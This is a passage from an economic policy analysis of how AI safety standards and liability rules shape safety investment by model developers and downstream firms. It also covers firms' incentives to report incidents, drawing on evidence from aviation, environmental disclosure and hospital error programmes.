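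In both models, a minimum standard for the developer alone never makes the final product less safe, and a strict standard for downstream firms makes it safer unless it drives a company out of the market. The risk of backfiring comes from weak standards that apply mainly to downstream firms, so a legislature that does not know which model is right should not rely on them alone. Adding a real minimum for the developer could also spare small firms from paying for all the safety work, though Tsoy's results are a reason to check that those firms don't cut back their own.

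### What both models leave out

Both models are of limited use for understanding catastrophes. Tsoy explicitly excludes them and studies smaller errors that follow scaling laws. Laufer and colleagues represent every kind of safety with a single number. Neither model accounts for harm greater than the responsible company could pay for. A firm with €10 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether it causes €10 million of damage or €1 billion, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger accident.

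Both models also assume that companies obey the rules. In the 0.49 example, once the developer has invested nothing, the specialist earns 0.0049 by complying. If it ignored the floor and added its usual 0.25, it would earn 0.0625 before any fine. Final safety would then be 0.25, half what it would have been without the rule. A developer that expected the specialist to cheat would go back to investing 0.25. The worst result therefore occurs when the developer wrongly expects the specialist to comply.

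These models assume that downstream work can only add to safety, but fine-tuning can weaken an AI system's safety training. Laufer and colleagues mention this in a footnote as a subject for further research. If their analysis included this damage, a minimum safety standard for the specialist might do more good than their results suggest, because it would also limit the damage.

### Incentives to report or stay silent

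Neither model treats reporting as a separate choice, although reporting affects how much companies invest. In Tsoy's model, a firm cares about accidents because they cost it money, and an accident that nobody traces to the firm costs it little. Suppose that doubling safety training halves the number of accidents. If the firm pays for only a quarter of its accidents because the rest stay hidden, Tsoy's formula implies that it will want half as much safety training, and have twice as many accidents, as it would if it paid for all of them.

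A company that finds a problem has to compare the cost of reporting it with the cost of staying silent and perhaps being caught. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can encourage reports with almost no loss of deterrence. If the fine for a hidden incident is €1 million and the regulator discovers one in ten, silence costs €100,000 on average. A €90,000 fine for self-reported incidents then makes reporting cheaper than silence, while causing an incident still costs nearly as much as before.

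A regulator controls only its own fines. If the software firm's report helped the injured patient win €1.5 million, a €10,000 reduction in its fine would make no difference to the firm.

A reporting duty on one company can make another more likely to report, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' game a duty on one company let the other do less. Suppose the hospital group must also tell the authority about the bleed, and this raises the chance of discovering the software firm's silence from 10% to 80%. The firm's expected fine for silence then rises from €100,000 to €800,000. The AI Act will have this effect on application providers, because deployers will have to report to both the provider and the authority. It will have much less effect on model developers, since no downstream party has to report that the underlying model was at fault.

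Unclear reporting rules make it easier for a company that fears punishment to avoid reporting an incident. Herbosch points out that the AI Act requires model developers to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and never adapted to models.

A company can also choose not to look for problems. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that making companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage internal investigations, because whatever a company finds may help to convict it. Similarly, a software firm might decide not to search its logs for wrong doses. Reducing fines for firms that report problems does not solve this unless they also face a penalty for failing to monitor.

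### Evidence on protecting those who report

No published study appears to have measured whether legal protection leads AI companies to report more incidents. The best evidence comes from other fields, especially aviation. In the United States, pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

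Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year. A rise that large is hard to explain without the protection, though publicity and a better reporting system probably contributed. Controllers also had less to lose by reporting than a company facing a lawsuit.

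Evidence about companies is more mixed. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) studied US industrial sites that had voluntarily disclosed environmental violations in return for lower penalties. These sites later complied better with the law, and regulators inspected them less. But companies that volunteer may already take compliance more seriously, so a similar programme for AI might mainly attract the developers that least need encouragement.

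Hospitals have some evidence that admitting mistakes need not be ruinous. After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia et al., 2010). The study could not prove that the programme caused the drop, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of that period. Still, the result offers some reassurance to a hospital group deciding whether to tell a patient that software suggested the wrong dose.

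A law can keep an incident report out of court without taking away the patient's claim. US law, for example, bars courts from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but victims can prove the same facts with other evidence. An AI law could do the same for a company's incident report while leaving the medical records and the assistant's logs available to the patient. It could also withdraw the protection if the company reported late or concealed what it knew.

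Employees who report problems risk their jobs rather than a fine, so they need a different kind of protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections give a company another reason to report an incident itself, because an employee may report it if the company doesn't.

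### Data that would decide between the models

Researchers could test the two models without waiting for a new law. When a developer releases a safer version of its model, Laufer and colleagues' game predicts that downstream firms will do as much safety work as before, so their products will become safer. Tsoy's model predicts that the firms will cut their own work and their products will stay about as safe, unless the developer has already done more than the firms wanted. Researchers would need data on the firms' spending on safety tests, filters and fine-tuning before and after the release. They would also need to run the same safety tests on the finished products, since a firm might spend less only because testing had become cheaper.

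The AI Act will directly test downstream rules when its first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. If the rules are weak and Laufer and colleagues are right, many regulated products will likely end up barely above the legal minimum, and developers will likely do less safety work on the underlying models. Researchers could compare these products with similar ones outside the EU that use different models, because neglect of a shared model would make both groups less safe. They would need to collect baseline measurements before the rules start, which gives them about a year.

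To study reporting, a regulator could have independent auditors search a random sample of companies' logs and complaints for incidents, then check what share of those incidents the companies had reported. A larger share in places with stronger protection would be good evidence that the protection worked.
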